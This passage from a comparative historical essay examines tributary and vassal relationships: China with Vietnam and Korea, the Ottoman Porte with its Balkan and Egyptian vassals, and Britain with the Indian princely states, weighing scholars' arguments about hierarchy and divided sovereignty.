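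They also acknowledge that they do not test whether hierarchy brings peace, a more basic limit, because Vietnam was in a hierarchical relationship with China throughout the period. A test would need years without that hierarchy, and their data contain none. Elsewhere in the article they claim more than this allows, for example when they attribute the long stability of the relationship to the "pacifying nature" of the tributary system.

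Finally, they infer that a hierarchy must have existed because China seldom tried to conquer Vietnam and Vietnam seldom armed or allied against China. This follows only if, without a hierarchy, strong states always try to conquer and weak ones always resist. Many do not, because conquest is expensive or resistance hopeless, and a survey of 2,000 years by William Wohlforth and others, which Kang cites, found that states do not always balance against stronger powers. The open recognition of rank is better evidence of hierarchy, and the envoys, seals and titles document it fully.

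The evidence supports the hypothesis about welcome interventions less well than Kang and colleagues think. In 1407 the appeal for Chinese help came from a member of a deposed dynasty, and in 1788 it came from the mother of a king whom rebels were driving out. The men who actually held power did not welcome the Chinese armies. Kang and colleagues also state that the Chinese left immediately in 1788, but a history they quote describes the rebel leader Nguyễn Huệ pushing Qing troops into and across the Red River.

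### The Ming occupation and the cost of conquest

The occupation of Vietnam began after Hồ Quý Ly deposed the Trần king in 1400. The Ming sent an escort to restore the old family, but Hồ's men ambushed it just inside the border. The Yongle emperor sent 215,000 soldiers to avenge the insult and then annexed the country. Lê Lợi led a ten-year revolt, avoiding open battle and cutting Chinese supply lines. By 1427 he held everything except Hanoi, and the Ming withdrew 86,000 men. He immediately offered tribute, and in 1431 the Ming recognised him as king. Kang and colleagues consider the occupation an anomaly, the only attempt at conquest in four centuries.

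Hui (2017), in *East Asia's Uneasy Long Peace in Historical Perspective*, attributes the peace that followed to the same war. The Song dynasty had invaded Vietnam twice and the Mongols three times, and the Vietnamese had repeatedly driven them out. Earlier dynasties had lost Vietnam when they were weak and still thought of it as a province to recover, but the Ming gave up this view after losing it at the height of their power. Kang had challenged sceptics to show Chinese officials debating the futility of invading. Hui replies that the first Ming emperor warned his heirs against copying Mongol overreach, and that the court that withdrew in 1427 cited the trouble Vietnam had given the Han dynasty more than a thousand years earlier.

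Her account explains the timing better than Kang's does, because Vietnam was as Confucian in 1400 as it was in 1450. It explains the form of the peace less well. The Vietnamese victor had just destroyed a Ming army and could have claimed equality, yet he asked for a title. He may have been trying to placate a neighbour that could invade again, and submission also gave the Ming a dignified way to leave.

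The two explanations are hard to separate because, as Hui herself notes, Vietnam and Korea took from China the centralised bureaucracy that went with Confucian learning, and it helped them raise taxes and large armies under unified command. The states that shared China's culture were therefore also the ones best able to resist it. In Yunnan, a weaker neighbour of China bordering Vietnam, the Mongols destroyed the independent kingdom of Dali in 1253. The Ming later took over the region, settled it with soldiers and peasants, and replaced native chiefs with officials. This fits Hui's view, but Kang could also claim the case because Dali was a Buddhist kingdom outside the Confucian group.

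### Whether rank followed power

Yuan-kang Wang, a political scientist who explains Chinese policy by the distribution of power, studied an earlier period, from 960 to 1234, and Kang summarises his findings. The Song dynasty then faced the Liao, a northern empire of comparable strength. After fifty years of war the two made a treaty in 1005, under which their emperors treated each other as equals and the Song paid the Liao silver and silk every year. Wang infers that China demanded deference when it was strong and dropped the demand when it met a rival it could not defeat. On this view, an observer can learn from the ceremony which side was stronger, but little else.

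Kang answers that different centuries had different systems, and that the Liao rejected Chinese civilisation and so could not agree with the Song about status. He contrasts them with Koryo, the Korean kingdom of the time, which he says valued that civilisation and paid tribute to the Song but not to the Liao. Chen's survey, however, names the Liao among the courts that received tribute from Koryo and invested its kings. Much as Wang would expect, Koryo submitted to the Liao after they invaded in 993, although it admired the Song.

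Something similar happened again in the period that Kang studies. The Manchus invaded Korea in 1627 and 1636–37, before they conquered China, and forced the Korean king to transfer his allegiance from the Ming to them. This began the tributary relationship between the Qing and Korea, which Kang counts as part of the long peace. Many educated Koreans still regarded the Manchus as barbarians and privately counted the years from the last Ming emperor's reign, while their official letters carried the Qing date. Kang replies that people who obeyed only from fear would not have cared whether their overlord was civilised. The Koreans did share the Chinese standard of legitimacy, but they thought the Qing failed to meet it. Peace between the two countries still lasted more than two centuries.

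Korea's conduct in the years just before the second invasion supports Kang's argument. The Ming were collapsing and the Manchus were the nearer and more dangerous power, but the Korean court stayed loyal to the Ming and suffered for it. Rank and power predict different choices here, and the Koreans followed rank. Gratitude and the hope of renewed help probably counted too, since Ming armies had rescued Korea from a Japanese invasion a generation earlier.

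### The wars that the claim leaves out

Hui lists the six major wars that Kang's book records for the region between 1368 and 1841: the Ming war in Vietnam, the Japanese invasion of Korea from 1592 to 1598, the Manchu conquest of China, the Manchu invasions of Korea, the Qing conquest of Xinjiang and the Opium War. Kang counts only the first two as wars between Sinicised states. Hui observes that the Manchus appear on this list as nomads when they attack Korea and as Chinese when they conquer Xinjiang. She would add the Qing expedition to Vietnam in 1788. According to Chinese records, about 8,000 men went and 5,000 returned, while Vietnamese records put the invading force at 200,000.

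China fought large wars against powers outside the list of Sinicised states. The Qing fought the Zunghars, a Mongol power in Central Asia, for most of a century and destroyed them in the 1750s. The Qing also invaded Burma four times between 1765 and 1769. At their height, they ruled about twice the territory of the Ming. The historian Morris Rossabi argues that such wars contradict the idea of a peaceful order based on rank.

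Kang replies that he never claimed otherwise. He limits the peace to "relations among the major states", and he thinks critics who look only at the places where there was fighting will overestimate how common war was. An adequate theory has to explain both the violent frontier and the quiet one. This is a fair reply to Rossabi, but it leaves little evidence. The four states make six pairs, and only China and Korea, and China and Vietnam, shared a land border. Sea or distance kept most of the others apart. Both bordering pairs had a major invasion after 1368, if we count the Manchus, who were about to rule China, as the Chinese state. So did Japan and Korea, across a narrow strait. Long periods of peace followed these wars, and Kang's evidence is better for explaining how the states maintained that peace than for showing that shared belief prevented war in the first place.

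### Doubts about a single system

The American historian John K. Fairbank popularized the phrase "tributary system" but had doubts about it. Chinese officials recorded every foreign embassy as a tribute mission, including Lord Macartney's, which Britain sent in 1793 to negotiate trade. Fairbank asked what this implied about the missions of earlier millennia, and wrote that the order was a unified concept only on the Chinese side. Some later historians call the system wishful thinking by the court. Political scientists kept the phrase, and Wang (2021), in *The Strange Journey of the Tributary System*, describes it as their dominant framework for studying East Asian history.

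Chen defends the substance but prefers the name "investiture-tribute system", since "tribute" suggests goods moving one way. Participants' motives also differed. Korean and Vietnamese rulers wanted security and recognition, Ryukyu also wanted trade, and Japan had left by the end of the sixteenth century. Lee (2016), in *China's Hegemony*, finds that Korean and Japanese leaders accepted or defied Chinese rank according to what would strengthen them at home. Japan's rulers even set up a miniature tributary order around themselves. Domestic politics also helps to explain why new dynasties were so eager for investiture, since Yi Songgye, Lê Lợi and Mạc Đăng Dung had all taken power by force and could use outside recognition.

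These doubts count more against the idea of a uniform system that all its members believed in than against the existence of ranks. Korean kings sent envoys and dated their letters by the Chinese calendar, whatever they thought in private.

### What the emperor could command

Tributaries made most of their own decisions about going to war. Vietnam conquered Cham territory over several centuries, although the Chams appealed to China and the Ming briefly tried to settle the dispute. Korea had less freedom under the Qing, and sent musketeers to fight for the dynasty against the Russians in the 1650s. Tributaries also conducted their own diplomacy with other neighbours, and Korea and Vietnam received tribute from smaller peoples. Judged by how freely it made war and treaties, Vietnam was nearer to independence than to hegemony on Watson's spectrum for most of the period, while Korea after 1637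 was further from independence.

The emperor confirmed kings more often than he chose them. He could withhold recognition or lower a ruler's title, as in 1540, but a usurper who kept power usually received the imperial seal eventually. Nguyễn Huệ received it after beating a Qing army. In 1593 the Ming recognised the victorious Lê dynasty but secured the border district of Cao Bằng for the defeated Mạc.

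Tributary kings ran their own courts and collected their own taxes. Their subjects could not appeal to Beijing, which dealt only with crimes that crossed the border. The tribute was usually a modest burden, but the early Ming continued the Mongol practice of demanding people as well as large quantities of goods from Korea.

Chen holds that the Chinese courts always accepted a duty to protect their tributaries. The main example is the war of 1592 to 1598, when Ming armies helped expel the Japanese from Korea and the court refused to let Japan annex four Korean provinces. According to Wang's figures, which Hui cites, the war cost about two years of the dynasty's income. Hui and Wang point out that the Japanese ruler, Toyotomi Hideyoshi, had announced that China was his real target, so the Ming were also defending themselves. In 1609, when Satsuma attacked Ryukyu and China was not in danger,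 the Ming sent no army.

A tributary with a grievance had nobody above the emperor to complain to. It could petition him, evade him or fight him, and Vietnam fought successfully. It could not easily call on fellow subordinates, because each dealt with Beijing separately, and Chen regards the lack of an alliance among them as the order's structural weakness. This also hurt the emperor. When Japan moved to annex Ryukyu in the 1870s, the Qing protested through their minister in Tokyo and asked former US president Ulysses S. Grant to mediate, but they had no league of tributaries to call on.

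## The Ottoman Empire's vassal states: Moldavia, Wallachia, Egypt and Bulgaria

Unlike China's tributaries, which seldom had another great power to turn to, the Ottoman sultan's vassals had several, with Russia and Austria on their borders and French and British fleets off their coasts. The sultan ruled Anatolia, the Balkans and most of the Arab lands from Istanbul, in some places through local rulers who kept their own governments. Europeans called his central government the Sublime Porte, or simply the Porte. Between 1774 and 1914, its rivals became increasingly involved in its dealings with these rulers. Moldavia, Wallachia and Bulgaria became independent, while Egypt became a British protectorate.

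### Tribute without a treaty

Wallachia first paid tribute late in the fourteenth century and Moldavia in the middle of the fifteenth. At first they paid to stop invasions and withheld the money when they dared. Mayuzumi, in *The Appearance of Vassal States and “Suzerainty” in the Ottoman Empire*, dates their lasting submission to the first half of the sixteenth century, when Ottoman armies took Belgrade and then much of Hungary. After that, the princes sent a yearly tax and presents to the court, sold food to Istanbul at official prices below the market, supported the sultan's campaigns, and reported news from Christian Europe. In return, the Ottoman government protected them, left their institutions alone and let the local nobles elect the princes.

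Mayuzumi thinks that no general treaty ever set out these terms. Instead, orders from Istanbul became custom over time. The principalities' legal position was also loosely defined. Jurists of the Ottomans' school of Islamic law counted them as enemy territory because Islamic law did not apply there, while officials called their inhabitants protected subjects and their princes the sultan's servants. Nobody had to resolve this contradiction as long as the Ottoman army was the strongest in the region.

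Because the terms rested on custom, the Porte could also change them. In 1711 Prince Dimitrie Cantemir of Moldavia joined Peter the Great of Russia in a losing war against the sultan. The Porte then stopped accepting locally elected princes and sent Phanariots, members of wealthy Greek Orthodox families in Istanbul, whom it thought more loyal. The Phanariots paid heavily for the office and recovered the money from their subjects, and the local nobles again looked to Russia and Austria for help.

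### From Russia's right to speak to Romanian independence

Russia occupied Moldavia and Wallachia in the war of 1768–74. Prussia and Austria, alarmed by its advance, pressed it to give them back. Russia returned them on conditions in the Treaty of Küçük Kaynarca (1774). The principalities would pay tribute every two years and no other tax, and each could keep a representative in Istanbul. Russian envoys could speak on their behalf, and the Porte promised to listen with the respect due to a friendly power. The Porte could read this as a promise of courtesy, while Russia could treat any failure to act on its advice as a breach of the treaty.

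In 1776 the sultan issued edicts that fixed the sums the principalities owed. In 1784 he agreed on the edicts' contents with Russia, which turned instructions to his subordinates into obligations to a foreign government. An edict of 1802 gave Russia a say in appointing and dismissing the princes. When Sultan Selim III dismissed both princes in 1806 without consulting Russia, he had to reinstate them, and Russian troops invaded anyway. The peace of 1812 confirmed the principalities' privileges and gave Russia the eastern half of Moldavia, known as Bessarabia.

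The word suzerainty first appeared in an Ottoman treaty in 1800, when Russia and the Porte, briefly allied against France, set up a republic in the Ionian Islands off western Greece. The Ottoman text transliterated the French words for suzerain and vassal and explained them, presumably because its readers did not know them. The sultan was suzerain in title, but Russian troops held the islands. In 1829, after another Russian victory, the Treaty of Adrianople applied the word to Moldavia and Wallachia. It stated that they had placed themselves under the Porte's suzerainty by a "capitulation", or agreement, and that Russia guaranteed their prosperity. Fujinami, in *Between Sovereignty and Suzerainty*, calls the old agreement a myth. The myth was useful to the Romanians because it presented favours that a sultan could withdraw as terms that he had accepted.

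Russia's exclusive position ended with its defeat in the Crimean War. The Treaty of Paris (1856) kept the principalities under the Porte's suzerainty, but it made all the signatories joint guarantors of their privileges and barred any one of them from intervening alone. In 1858 the powers required each principality to have its own prince, but the following year both assemblies elected the same man, Alexandru Ioan Cuza. The guarantors disagreed about whether to object, and the Porte could not act without them. In 1862 the principalities became one state, Romania.

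Romania let Russian troops march through to attack the Ottomans in 1877, declared independence, and fought on the Russian side. The Congress of Berlin recognised its independence in 1878, on condition that Romania return to its ally Russia the strip of Bessarabia that Moldavia had recovered in 1856. In compensation, Romania received Dobruja, on the Black Sea coast, which it wanted less.

### Egypt from the 1841 settlement to the British protectorate

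Mehmet Ali, the sultan's governor of Egypt from 1805, was for a time stronger than the sultan. *Mr. Comanos to Mr. Evarts*, an American diplomatic dispatch that enclosed translations of the main documents, puts his forces in 1839 at 140,000 men or more. His army had conquered Syria, and the Ottoman admiral had handed him the entire fleet. In July 1840 Britain, Austria, Prussia and Russia signed a convention with the Ottoman government to restrain him. It offered him hereditary rule of Egypt and lifetime rule of southern Syria if he accepted within ten days, or Egypt alone if he accepted within twenty. He refused, the sultan declared him deposed, and British and Austrian ships bombarded the Syrian coast.

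After defeating Muhammad Ali, the governor of Egypt, the four powers pressed the sultan to forgive him. The first decree of investiture, in February 1841, let the sultan choose the heir from among the governor's sons and take a quarter of Egypt's revenues, and it barred the governor from appointing officers above lieutenant. The powers urged milder terms. Under the decree of June 1841, the eldest male heir succeeded, the tribute was a fixed sum, and the governor could appoint officers up to colonel. The army still could not exceed 18,000 men in peacetime, the governor needed permission to build warships, and his coins bore the sultan's name. A breach of any condition would end the family's hereditary right.

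Legally, this made Egypt less than a vassal state. The four powers described Mehmet Ali as a subject governing a province that was an integral part of the empire, where all Ottoman laws and treaties applied. Fujinami therefore insists that Egypt was under Ottoman sovereignty, not suzerainty. He suggests that Britain preferred this because the low-tariff Anglo-Ottoman treaty of 1838 would then cover Egyptian trade.

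His grandson Ismail bargained with the Porte directly. In the late 1860s, while the Ottomans faced a revolt in Crete, he obtained the title of khedive and succession from father to son, and later wider powers to borrow abroad. The tribute also rose, and by Comanos's dollar values it was about two and a half times as high in 1879 as after an early reduction. Ismail's debts led European creditors and then their governments to intervene, and in 1879 those governments had the sultan depose him. Three years later Egyptian officers rose against the khedive and foreign control, and Britain invaded and remained in Egypt.

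Britain did not annex Egypt. *Empire by Law* (Genell 2013) shows that Britain's legal case for the occupation required it to keep Ottoman institutions. A khedive invested by the sultan still reigned, while British officials told his ministers what to do. Egypt still paid tribute, but the money went toward Ottoman debts. All Egyptians were legally Ottoman subjects, although *The Legal Status of Ottoman Subjects in British Egypt* (Hanley 2014) finds that few were treated as such in practice. In 1906 Britain and the sultan disputed the border between Egypt and the rest of his empire, and Britain won.

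When the Ottomans entered the First World War on Germany's side, Britain deposed the khedive and declared a protectorate over Egypt in December 1914. The declaration ended the Ottoman government's "rights of suzerainty", a term that the convention of 1840 had avoided. *The End of Occupation*, a conference paper on these events, argues that this break, and the formal independence that Britain granted in 1922, removed Egypt from international dispute and brought it under more direct British control. On this account, the sultan's empty title had some value to Egyptians, since other states could cite it against Britain. It is hard to say how much, because the war had also given Britain new reasons to tighten its hold. France, the power most likely to object, had in 1904 stopped asking Britain for a departure date.

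### What a tributary principality did in practice

Russia planned a large Bulgaria after defeating the Ottomans in 1878, but Britain and Austria-Hungary objected, and the Congress of Berlin divided it. The treaty's first article made the north an "autonomous and tributary Principality" under the sultan's suzerainty, with a Christian government and a militia (Internet Modern History Sourcebook, *The Treaty of Berlin, 1878*). The south, Eastern Rumelia, remained an Ottoman province with special institutions. A European commission wrote its statute, and Vasileva (2026) describes the British delegate's work on the commission as an instrument of British policy.

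The Treaty of Berlin left the powers to fix Bulgaria's tribute. They never did, so Bulgaria, though legally a tributary principality, paid none on its own account. The Bulgarians elected their prince, and the Porte confirmed him with the powers' assent. In the first years Russia had more influence than the sultan, since Russian officers commanded the army and Russian generals held ministries.

In September 1885 rebels in Eastern Rumelia proclaimed union with Bulgaria. Prince Alexander accepted against the wishes of the tsar, who withdrew his officers. The sultan protested but sent no troops. Serbia, which wanted compensation for Bulgaria's gain, attacked in November. The Bulgarians beat the Serbs at Slivnitsa and advanced into Serbia until Austria-Hungary threatened to intervene. A vassal had defeated an independent kingdom without its suzerain's help, although the sultan's delegate signed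 the peace treaty alongside Bulgaria's. In 1886 the Porte agreed to appoint the prince of Bulgaria as governor of Eastern Rumelia. The prince therefore held Bulgaria under Ottoman suzerainty and Eastern Rumelia under Ottoman sovereignty, an arrangement Fujinami calls a legal chimera.

Pro-Russian officers kidnapped Alexander that summer, and he abdicated. His successor, Ferdinand of Saxe-Coburg, reigned for almost nine years without the sultan's confirmation because Russia opposed it. The sultan confirmed him in 1896, once Russia relented.

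Bulgaria also signed commercial agreements and sent delegates to the Hague peace conferences of 1899 and 1907. The 1899 conventions listed the prince of Bulgaria last, directly after the sultan and out of alphabetical order. In 1907 he was listed in alphabetical order, between Brazil and Chile. Rank still caused offence in Istanbul in September 1908, when the Ottoman foreign minister left Bulgaria's agent out of a dinner for foreign envoys. Bulgaria declared independence the next month. The Porte accepted this in 1909 in return for a payment, which Russia largely covered by cancelling Ottoman war debts.

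### Why the lawyers could not agree

European lawyers called such states semi-sovereign, meaning that they governed themselves at home but had only part of an independent state's standing abroad. The lawyers disagreed about the suzerain's role in these states' foreign relations. Lassa Oppenheim, whose textbook was among the most widely used in English, wrote in 1905 that no general rule was possible because "everything depends upon the special case". He still held that suzerainty was not sovereignty, since otherwise a vassal could have no foreign relations of its own. But his list of vassals included Egypt and Crete, over which the great powers acknowledged the sultan's sovereignty. The 1912 edition of his *International Law. A Treatise* allows a protector to intervene in all of a protected state's external affairs and a suzerain to intervene in "many affairs" of the vassal, but does not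 specify which.

The English jurist John Westlake thought Egypt under British occupation was too anomalous to classify. The Swiss jurist Johann Caspar Bluntschli thought vassal status was always temporary. He argued that sovereignty tends towards unity, so a vassal sooner or later becomes independent or is absorbed by its suzerain. In the early 1870s he wrote that Turkey was the only place where this had not yet happened. After 1878 he wrote that it had happened there too, although the Treaty of Berlin had just made Bulgaria a new vassal. He was right about how vassalage would end, but it could last a long time. By 1878 Wallachia had paid tribute, with interruptions, for more than four centuries.

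Fujinami documents from the treaties that diplomats chose "suzerainty" because it was not clearly distinct from sovereignty, so each party could read it as it liked. Bluntschli's idea of a natural unity does not account for this. The French version of an 1838 decree for Serbia, another autonomous principality, protected the Porte's rights of suzerainty, while the Turkish version protected its sovereign rights as owner of the land. The Porte also invented the category of "privileged provinces", which grouped Romania and Serbia with Egypt. The Ottoman constitution of 1876 declared these provinces part of an indivisible empire, and the Romanians protested.

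The distinction hardly mattered to foreign merchants, since the Porte's commercial treaties of 1861 applied equally in Egypt, Serbia and the Romanian principalities. It mattered more for the empire's own standing. Genell (2016), in *Autonomous Provinces and the Problem of ‘Semi-Sovereignty’ in European International Law*, finds that lawyers treated such provinces as a normal feature of Ottoman government before 1878 and as a sign of diminished sovereignty afterwards. Ottoman lawyers answered that Canada had its own constitutional ties to London and was still British. Daniel Neep doubts how far this defence can go. In *An Ottoman age of experiments*, a review in Engelsberg Ideas, he objects that if an occupied Egypt was compatible with Ottoman sovereignty, almost nothing could count against that sovereignty.

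### Who decided what

The princes of Moldavia and Wallachia had to support the sultan's wars, and Egypt's forces legally belonged to him, so only Bulgaria could fight a war of its own and remain a vassal. The Porte's commercial treaties covered all four vassals, but Bulgaria still made its own agreements, and Egypt did so within limits set by the sultan's decrees.

The sultan invested every ruler, but he freely chose the princes of Moldavia and Wallachia only during the Phanariot century, and Russia gained a say in the choice after 1802. His officials did not tax the inhabitants. Instead, the rulers sent him a lump sum. Local courts judged the inhabitants, but resident Europeans in all these lands answered largely to their own consuls under old trading privileges called capitulations.

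The sultan owed his vassals protection but was increasingly unable to provide it. He ceded Moldavian land to Austria in 1775 and to Russia in 1812. Vassals had no court to hear their grievances, so they turned to other powers. The Porte also needed foreign fleets to enforce its sentence on Mehmet Ali, and had to accept foreign advice about his pardon.

### The second patron

Before 1774 the sultan could replace a Moldavian prince by decree. After that, replacing one could start a war with Russia, as it did in 1806. The prince had gained protection without raising troops, because the sultan now had to consider how Russia, the prince's other patron, would respond. Russia also had the prince's privileges put in writing, which the Ottoman government had never needed to do.

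A patron that can protect a vassal can usually also coerce it. Russian armies came to defend the principalities' rights and stayed to govern them, most thoroughly under Count Kiselev in the early 1830s. Russia replaced the Ottomans as overlord altogether in the Crimean Khanate, a Muslim vassal north of the Black Sea. The treaty of 1774 made the Khanate independent of the sultan, which left it with no power obliged to defend it, and Russia annexed it nine years later.

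The vassals fared better when several powers restrained one another. After 1856 no guarantor of Romania could act alone, which allowed Cuza's double election to succeed. Russia could bring down a Bulgarian prince in 1886 but could not occupy the country, since Austria-Hungary and Britain would have resisted. Britain faced little such resistance in Egypt, especially after its bargain with France in 1904. Having two overlords was not enough to protect a vassal, as Ryukyu's kings had found when Satsuma and China both profited from the same arrangement.

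Religion is a rival explanation. Fujinami counts five territories in which the Porte and the powers agreed on Ottoman suzerainty, and Christians were the majority in all of them. European governments found it easier to free Christians from a sultan than to recognise a Muslim state, and the Suez Canal gave Britain a reason to stay in Egypt that no power had in Wallachia. There are too few cases to separate these influences cleanly. But sharing a religion with its protector did not guarantee a vassal's survival. The Christian king of eastern Georgia, whose Persian overlords were Muslims, accepted Russian protection in 1783, and Russia annexed his kingdom in 1801.

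## The princely states of India under British paramountcy

Some of the Ottoman sultan's vassals gained from the competition among Russia, Austria and Britain for influence over them. The Indian princes had no such opportunity after about 1820, by which time Britain had defeated its French and Maratha rivals. British officials governed part of the country directly, as British India. In several hundred states around and between its provinces, princes governed under British supervision. Britain called its supreme authority over these states paramountcy, and based it partly on treaties and partly on usage, meaning what it had regularly done without effective objection.

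The three-member Indian States Committee (1929), which the British government appointed to examine its relationship with the princely states, counted 562 of them. They covered 598,138 square miles, or 38 per cent of India without Burma, and had 68.7 million people, a little over a fifth of the population. An official gazetteer counted 693 states in 1909, and historians usually give about 565 for 1947. The total depended on where officials drew the line between a state and a landed estate. Hyderabad, the largest state by population, had 12.5 million people and was about as big as England and Scotland together. One estate in Kathiawar, a peninsula in western India, had 184 inhabitants. The 327 smallest units, more than half of the total, held about one per cent of the princely territory.

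### Subsidiary alliances

Until 1858 Britain acted in India through the East India Company, a trading corporation that had become a territorial ruler. Richard Wellesley, its Governor-General from 1798, built a system of subsidiary alliances. Under these alliances, the Company stationed troops in a ruler's territory. The ruler paid for them, in cash or by ceding land, and gave up independent relations with other powers. A British representative, the Resident, lived at his court. Britain later adapted this method for protectorates in Africa and Malaya.

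The Nizam of Hyderabad signed first, in 1798, because he feared his Maratha neighbours. A second treaty in 1800 promised mutual defence against all enemies and let the Company settle his disputes with other rulers. In Article 15 the Company declared that it had "no manner of concern" with his relatives, subjects or servants, over whom he was "absolute". As written, this arrangement was close to what Watson calls hegemony.

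The East India Company did not stay out of Hyderabad's internal affairs for long. The Indian States Committee records that in 1804 the Company successfully pressed for its own candidate as chief minister. In 1815 the Company intervened when the Nizam's sons violently resisted his orders, and in 1820 it put British officers over the district administration because cultivators were leaving the land.

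The troops partly explain the change. A ruler protected by a British force had less reason to fear his neighbours or his own overtaxed subjects, and the Company became answerable for what he did under its protection. The troops were also expensive, and rulers who fell behind on payments had to give up land. Awadh, in the north, lost about half its territory in 1801. In 1853 the Nizam handed over the administration of Berar, a cotton-growing province, to pay for another force under British officers.

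### Annexation by lapse and the promise to stop

Hindu law allowed a childless man to adopt a son, who inherited as a natural son would. Lord Dalhousie, Governor-General from 1848 to 1856, accepted this for a ruler's private property but held that a dependent throne could pass to an adopted heir only with the Company's consent. When he refused consent, the state "lapsed" to the Company. He annexed Satara on this ground in 1848, and Jhansi and Nagpur a few years later. In 1856 he annexed Awadh, which had an heir, for misgovernment.

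In 1857 soldiers mutinied and peasants rebelled across much of northern India, and deposed rulers and landlords led revolts against the British. Saksena (2020), in *Jousting Over Jurisdiction*, notes that Jhansi and Awadh became centres of the rising, and that British administrators afterwards blamed it on their predecessors' zeal for reform. The Crown took over from the Company in 1858, and Queen Victoria proclaimed that she wanted no more territory in India. In 1860 the Viceroy, Lord Canning, set out the principles that Britain would preserve the states by recognising adopted heirs and would step in to prevent flagrant misgovernment. In 1862 he issued sanads, or formal grants, that guaranteed the right to adopt on condition of loyalty to the Crown.

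Canning's second principle followed from his first. If Britain would no longer annex badly run states, it had either to tolerate misrule or to correct it from outside. Britain largely kept its promise not to annex, and in 1881 it returned Mysore, which British officials had run since 1831, to its dynasty. Lake would expect such restraint from a superior that wanted its authority accepted, but Britain had learned it from an expensive war.

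### Maine's divisible sovereignty

Officials still had to define the states' legal status. They had to address the question in the early 1860s, when they proposed moving Bhavnagar, one of the Kathiawar states, from the supervision of magistrates in British India to that of Britain's political agent in the peninsula. The finance department asked whether Kathiawar was British territory, because ordinary legislation could make the change if it was, but a treaty of cession was needed if it was foreign. The provincial government in Bombay unanimously answered that Kathiawar was British, and its governor argued that the chiefs' few remaining rights did not amount to sovereignty.

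Henry Maine, the jurist and law member of the Viceroy's council, disagreed in a minute of March 1864. He wrote that sovereignty is a collection of separate powers, such as making war and peace, administering justice and legislating, and that nothing in international law prevents one ruler from holding some of them and another the rest. Independence cannot be divided in this way, because a ruler is independent only if he holds all the powers. In his view, India contained "every shade and variety of sovereignty" but only one independent sovereign, the British government.

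Maine treated the division of powers as a question of fact, to be settled in each case from treaties and, where the treaties did not cover a matter, from practice. He found that the Kathiawar chiefs had some civil and criminal jurisdiction, the right to coin money and, most importantly, immunity from foreign laws. Their land was therefore foreign territory, though they were not independent. The Secretary of State in London accepted a "modified form of sovereignty" for Kathiawar that December.

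Maine was arguing against John Austin, the English legal philosopher who defined law as the command of a sovereign and held that sovereignty could not be divided. Maine thought that Austin had generalised from the centralised states of western Europe, whereas most ancient empires had raised taxes and armies but left their subjects' laws largely alone. Manning and James later separated two meanings of sovereignty, a legal freedom and a status. Maine reserved the word "sovereignty" for the legal freedom and called the status "independence".

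The argument protected the chiefs from British legislation but exposed them to British intervention. Maine thought Britain was entitled to restore order in Kathiawar, just as the great powers would step in if a group of small European states were falling into chaos. And if practice shows who holds a power, each interference that a prince fails to stop becomes evidence of a right to interfere again. Officials of the Political Department, which handled relations with the states, developed this into a system of precedent. Charles Lewis Tupper's four-volume *Indian Political Practice* (1895) collected rulings on individual states and drew from them rules for all states, which could override a particular state's treaty. The manual was confidential, and in 1928 officials refused to show it to the princes' lawyers.

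### Quasi-sovereignty and the deposition of the Gaekwar

*From International Law to Imperial Constitutions* (Benton 2008) calls the position of such states quasi-sovereignty. On Benton's account, officials thought that neither international law nor the ordinary law of British India fully applied to the states, so they developed an "imperial law" that let them suspend legal rules when it suited them. She describes the states as anomalous zones in which imperial law applied differently and sometimes not at all. In 1889, for example, the Bombay government wanted to declare the Dangs, a tract on the edge of Baroda, part of British India. The central government preferred to leave the tract outside, under a British officer bound only by executive orders, which gave Britain more freedom of action than annexation would have.

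Her main case is Baroda, a rich state in western India whose ruler was called the Gaekwar. In 1873 the government of India appointed a commission to investigate complaints against the Gaekwar, Malhar Rao, who protested that his treaties did not warrant it. The Viceroy, Lord Northbrook, replied that a British force in Baroda guarded the Gaekwar's person and authority, and that he would not use it "to protect any one in a course of wrong-doing". By this reasoning, whoever upheld a government shared responsibility for its misrule and so had a duty to reform it. The British now used the presence of Wellesley's troops to justify interfering in matters that his treaties had left to the ruler.

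In November 1874 the Resident, Colonel Robert Phayre, reported that someone had tried to poison him. The government arrested the Gaekwar and appointed three British and three Indian commissioners to hear the evidence. It told them that the charge, if proved, would be tantamount to treason, an offence that only someone who owes allegiance can commit. The British members found against him, but the Indian members did not. British critics accused the Indian members of judging by political feeling.

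The government deposed him anyway in April 1875, on a charge of misrule that did not depend on a verdict about the poison. It gave the "sovereignty of Baroda" to a boy from another branch of the family. This supports Benton's reading, because the inquiry took the form of a trial but its result did not bind the government that had ordered it. The historian Ian Copland instead stresses a rivalry between the Bombay government, which Phayre served, and the Viceroy's council. That rivalry may explain how the crisis grew, but not why there was no rule to stop it.

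In Mecklenburg, the Holy Roman emperor took eleven years to suspend a duke, and the electors later restricted the emperor's power to do so. Britain removed the Gaekwar within six months of the alleged poisoning, and the other princes had no way to limit British power. Tupper cited the case in his manual as authority that "incorrigible misrule is a disqualification for sovereign power".

### What princes won by legal argument

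Saksena thinks Benton underrates how much both sides relied on law. Because nobody had drawn a clear line between imperial and international law, the princes' ministers could cite international lawyers too. They argued that sovereignty belongs to a territory and cannot be shared, so a state had jurisdiction over everyone and everything inside its borders. Britain, the stronger party, argued that sovereignty could be divided, because this allowed it to intervene inside a state without annexing it.

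Travancore, in the far south, had the best result. In 1868 one of its courts convicted John Liddell, a British subject, of theft. He petitioned the governor of Madras, citing an 1867 proclamation that gave the Madras High Court jurisdiction over Christian European British subjects in the state. Travancore's chief minister, T. Madhava Rao, replied, drawing on the standard treatises, that jurisdiction is inherent in sovereignty, that his state had never ceded it, and that a British Indian proclamation could not bind foreign territory. He also cited an 1837 British statement that Europeans living in the states were subject to local law.

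A majority of the Madras council accepted his case. Maine admitted that Travancore was right in theory but advised the government to find practical reasons for trying Europeans in Madras. In 1871 the central government ruled that no native state could try a European British subject under its own laws and procedure. Travancore protested, and the British Resident supported it. In 1874 the government accepted a compromise under which Christian judges of Travancore's courts, who could be European British subjects, would try such cases. By then Liddell had served his sentence, and London refused to ask for compensation.

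Travancore had earned a reputation for good administration, partly because Madhava Rao believed reform was the best protection against interference. The government cited Travancore's "progressive" courts as a reason for the concession. Tupper then used the Liddell case as a precedent for denying the same jurisdiction to other states.

Baroda did worse in a dispute over telegraphs. In 1883 the government of India asked it to apply the British Indian telegraph law to a line that ran entirely through its territory. Baroda's chief minister, Kazi Shahabuddin, replied that the line stood on Baroda's land and that Baroda had paid for it, which the government disputed. Baroda drafted its own law, which reserved licensing to itself. The government rejected it and later refused to permit new lines until Baroda gave way, despite the growing risk of railway accidents. In 1893 Baroda accepted the British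 law, but its courts kept jurisdiction over telegraph offences, except those committed by European British subjects.

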